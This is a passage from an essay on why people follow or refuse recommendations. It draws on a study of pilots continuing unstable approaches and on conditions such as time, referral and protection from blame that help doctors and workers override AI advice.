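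The foundation surveyed pilots and managers worldwide, in two separate online surveys, to find out why crews continue unstable approaches instead of going around. According to Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic for the conditions they fly in and were not very aware of the risks of continuing. Crews communicated poorly about the decision. Managers paid little attention to broken rules, and the industry had come to accept them as normal. Crews probably also learn from experience that they can break the rule, because nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing.

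Fear of punishment is not among the project's main findings. Many airlines promise not to blame crews for a go-around, but going around still causes delay, burns extra fuel and carries its own risk. Crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one in ten go-arounds. Some of the 388 decisions to continue may have been sensible, and Blajev and Curtis accept that the foundation's guidelines may encourage go-arounds when the risk is very low.

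They also say that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents, which is probably too high. Approach and landing account for about 65 per cent of accidents, and a go-around could have prevented 83 per cent of runway excursions (accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway). Multiplying the two gives 54 per cent, but this estimate is valid only if go-arounds would prevent other approach and landing accidents as often. Even so, the low compliance is striking, because these crews have clear authority, written criteria and no automated advice to continue.

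Blajev and Curtis recommend more realistic criteria, targets for compliance, and automatic alerts, which they think could be the most effective single measure. They also want managers to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Only the crew that carried on would then have to explain its decision. A hospital could do the same by asking doctors about a sample of the recommendations they accepted, so that refusing is no longer the only choice that requires an explanation.

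### What makes refusal usable

These cases and the earlier experiments suggest five things that help people to use a right to refuse. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | People rejected more wrong predictions with 25 seconds than with 10 | Minimum review times at work |
| A safe default | Nothing that separates its effect from other conditions | Holding irreversible actions until someone approves them |
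| Someone to refer the case to | Nothing that measures its effect on refusals of AI advice | A stop cord for doubtful recommendations |
| Protection from blame | How double reading and error rates affect jurors | A liability shield, and whether it would change what doctors do |
| A record of refusals and their results | Immediate feedback helped people resist a chatbot with a poor record | Tracking the results of doctors' decisions and sharing them |

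A referral can also discourage people from refusing if they need approval first. Toyota's team leader comes to help a worker who has a doubt, whereas call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation. They still declined about a third of these investigations, but nobody knows how many they would have declined if they hadn't needed approval.

Myers and his co-authors propose the record in the last row, along with checklists and simulated cases in which doctors can practise overriding an AI without risk to patients. Collecting results would help most if hospitals included the refusals that turned out to be right, since those don't show up in lawsuits. But the record could also deter refusals. Mock jurors were harsher when a radiologist had dismissed a stored AI flag, so a hospital that logs every disagreement may be collecting evidence against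 its own staff. Many American states keep hospitals' internal peer reviews out of malpractice trials. To get honest reasons for refusals, a hospital would need to know whether that protection covers its log before asking doctors to fill it in.
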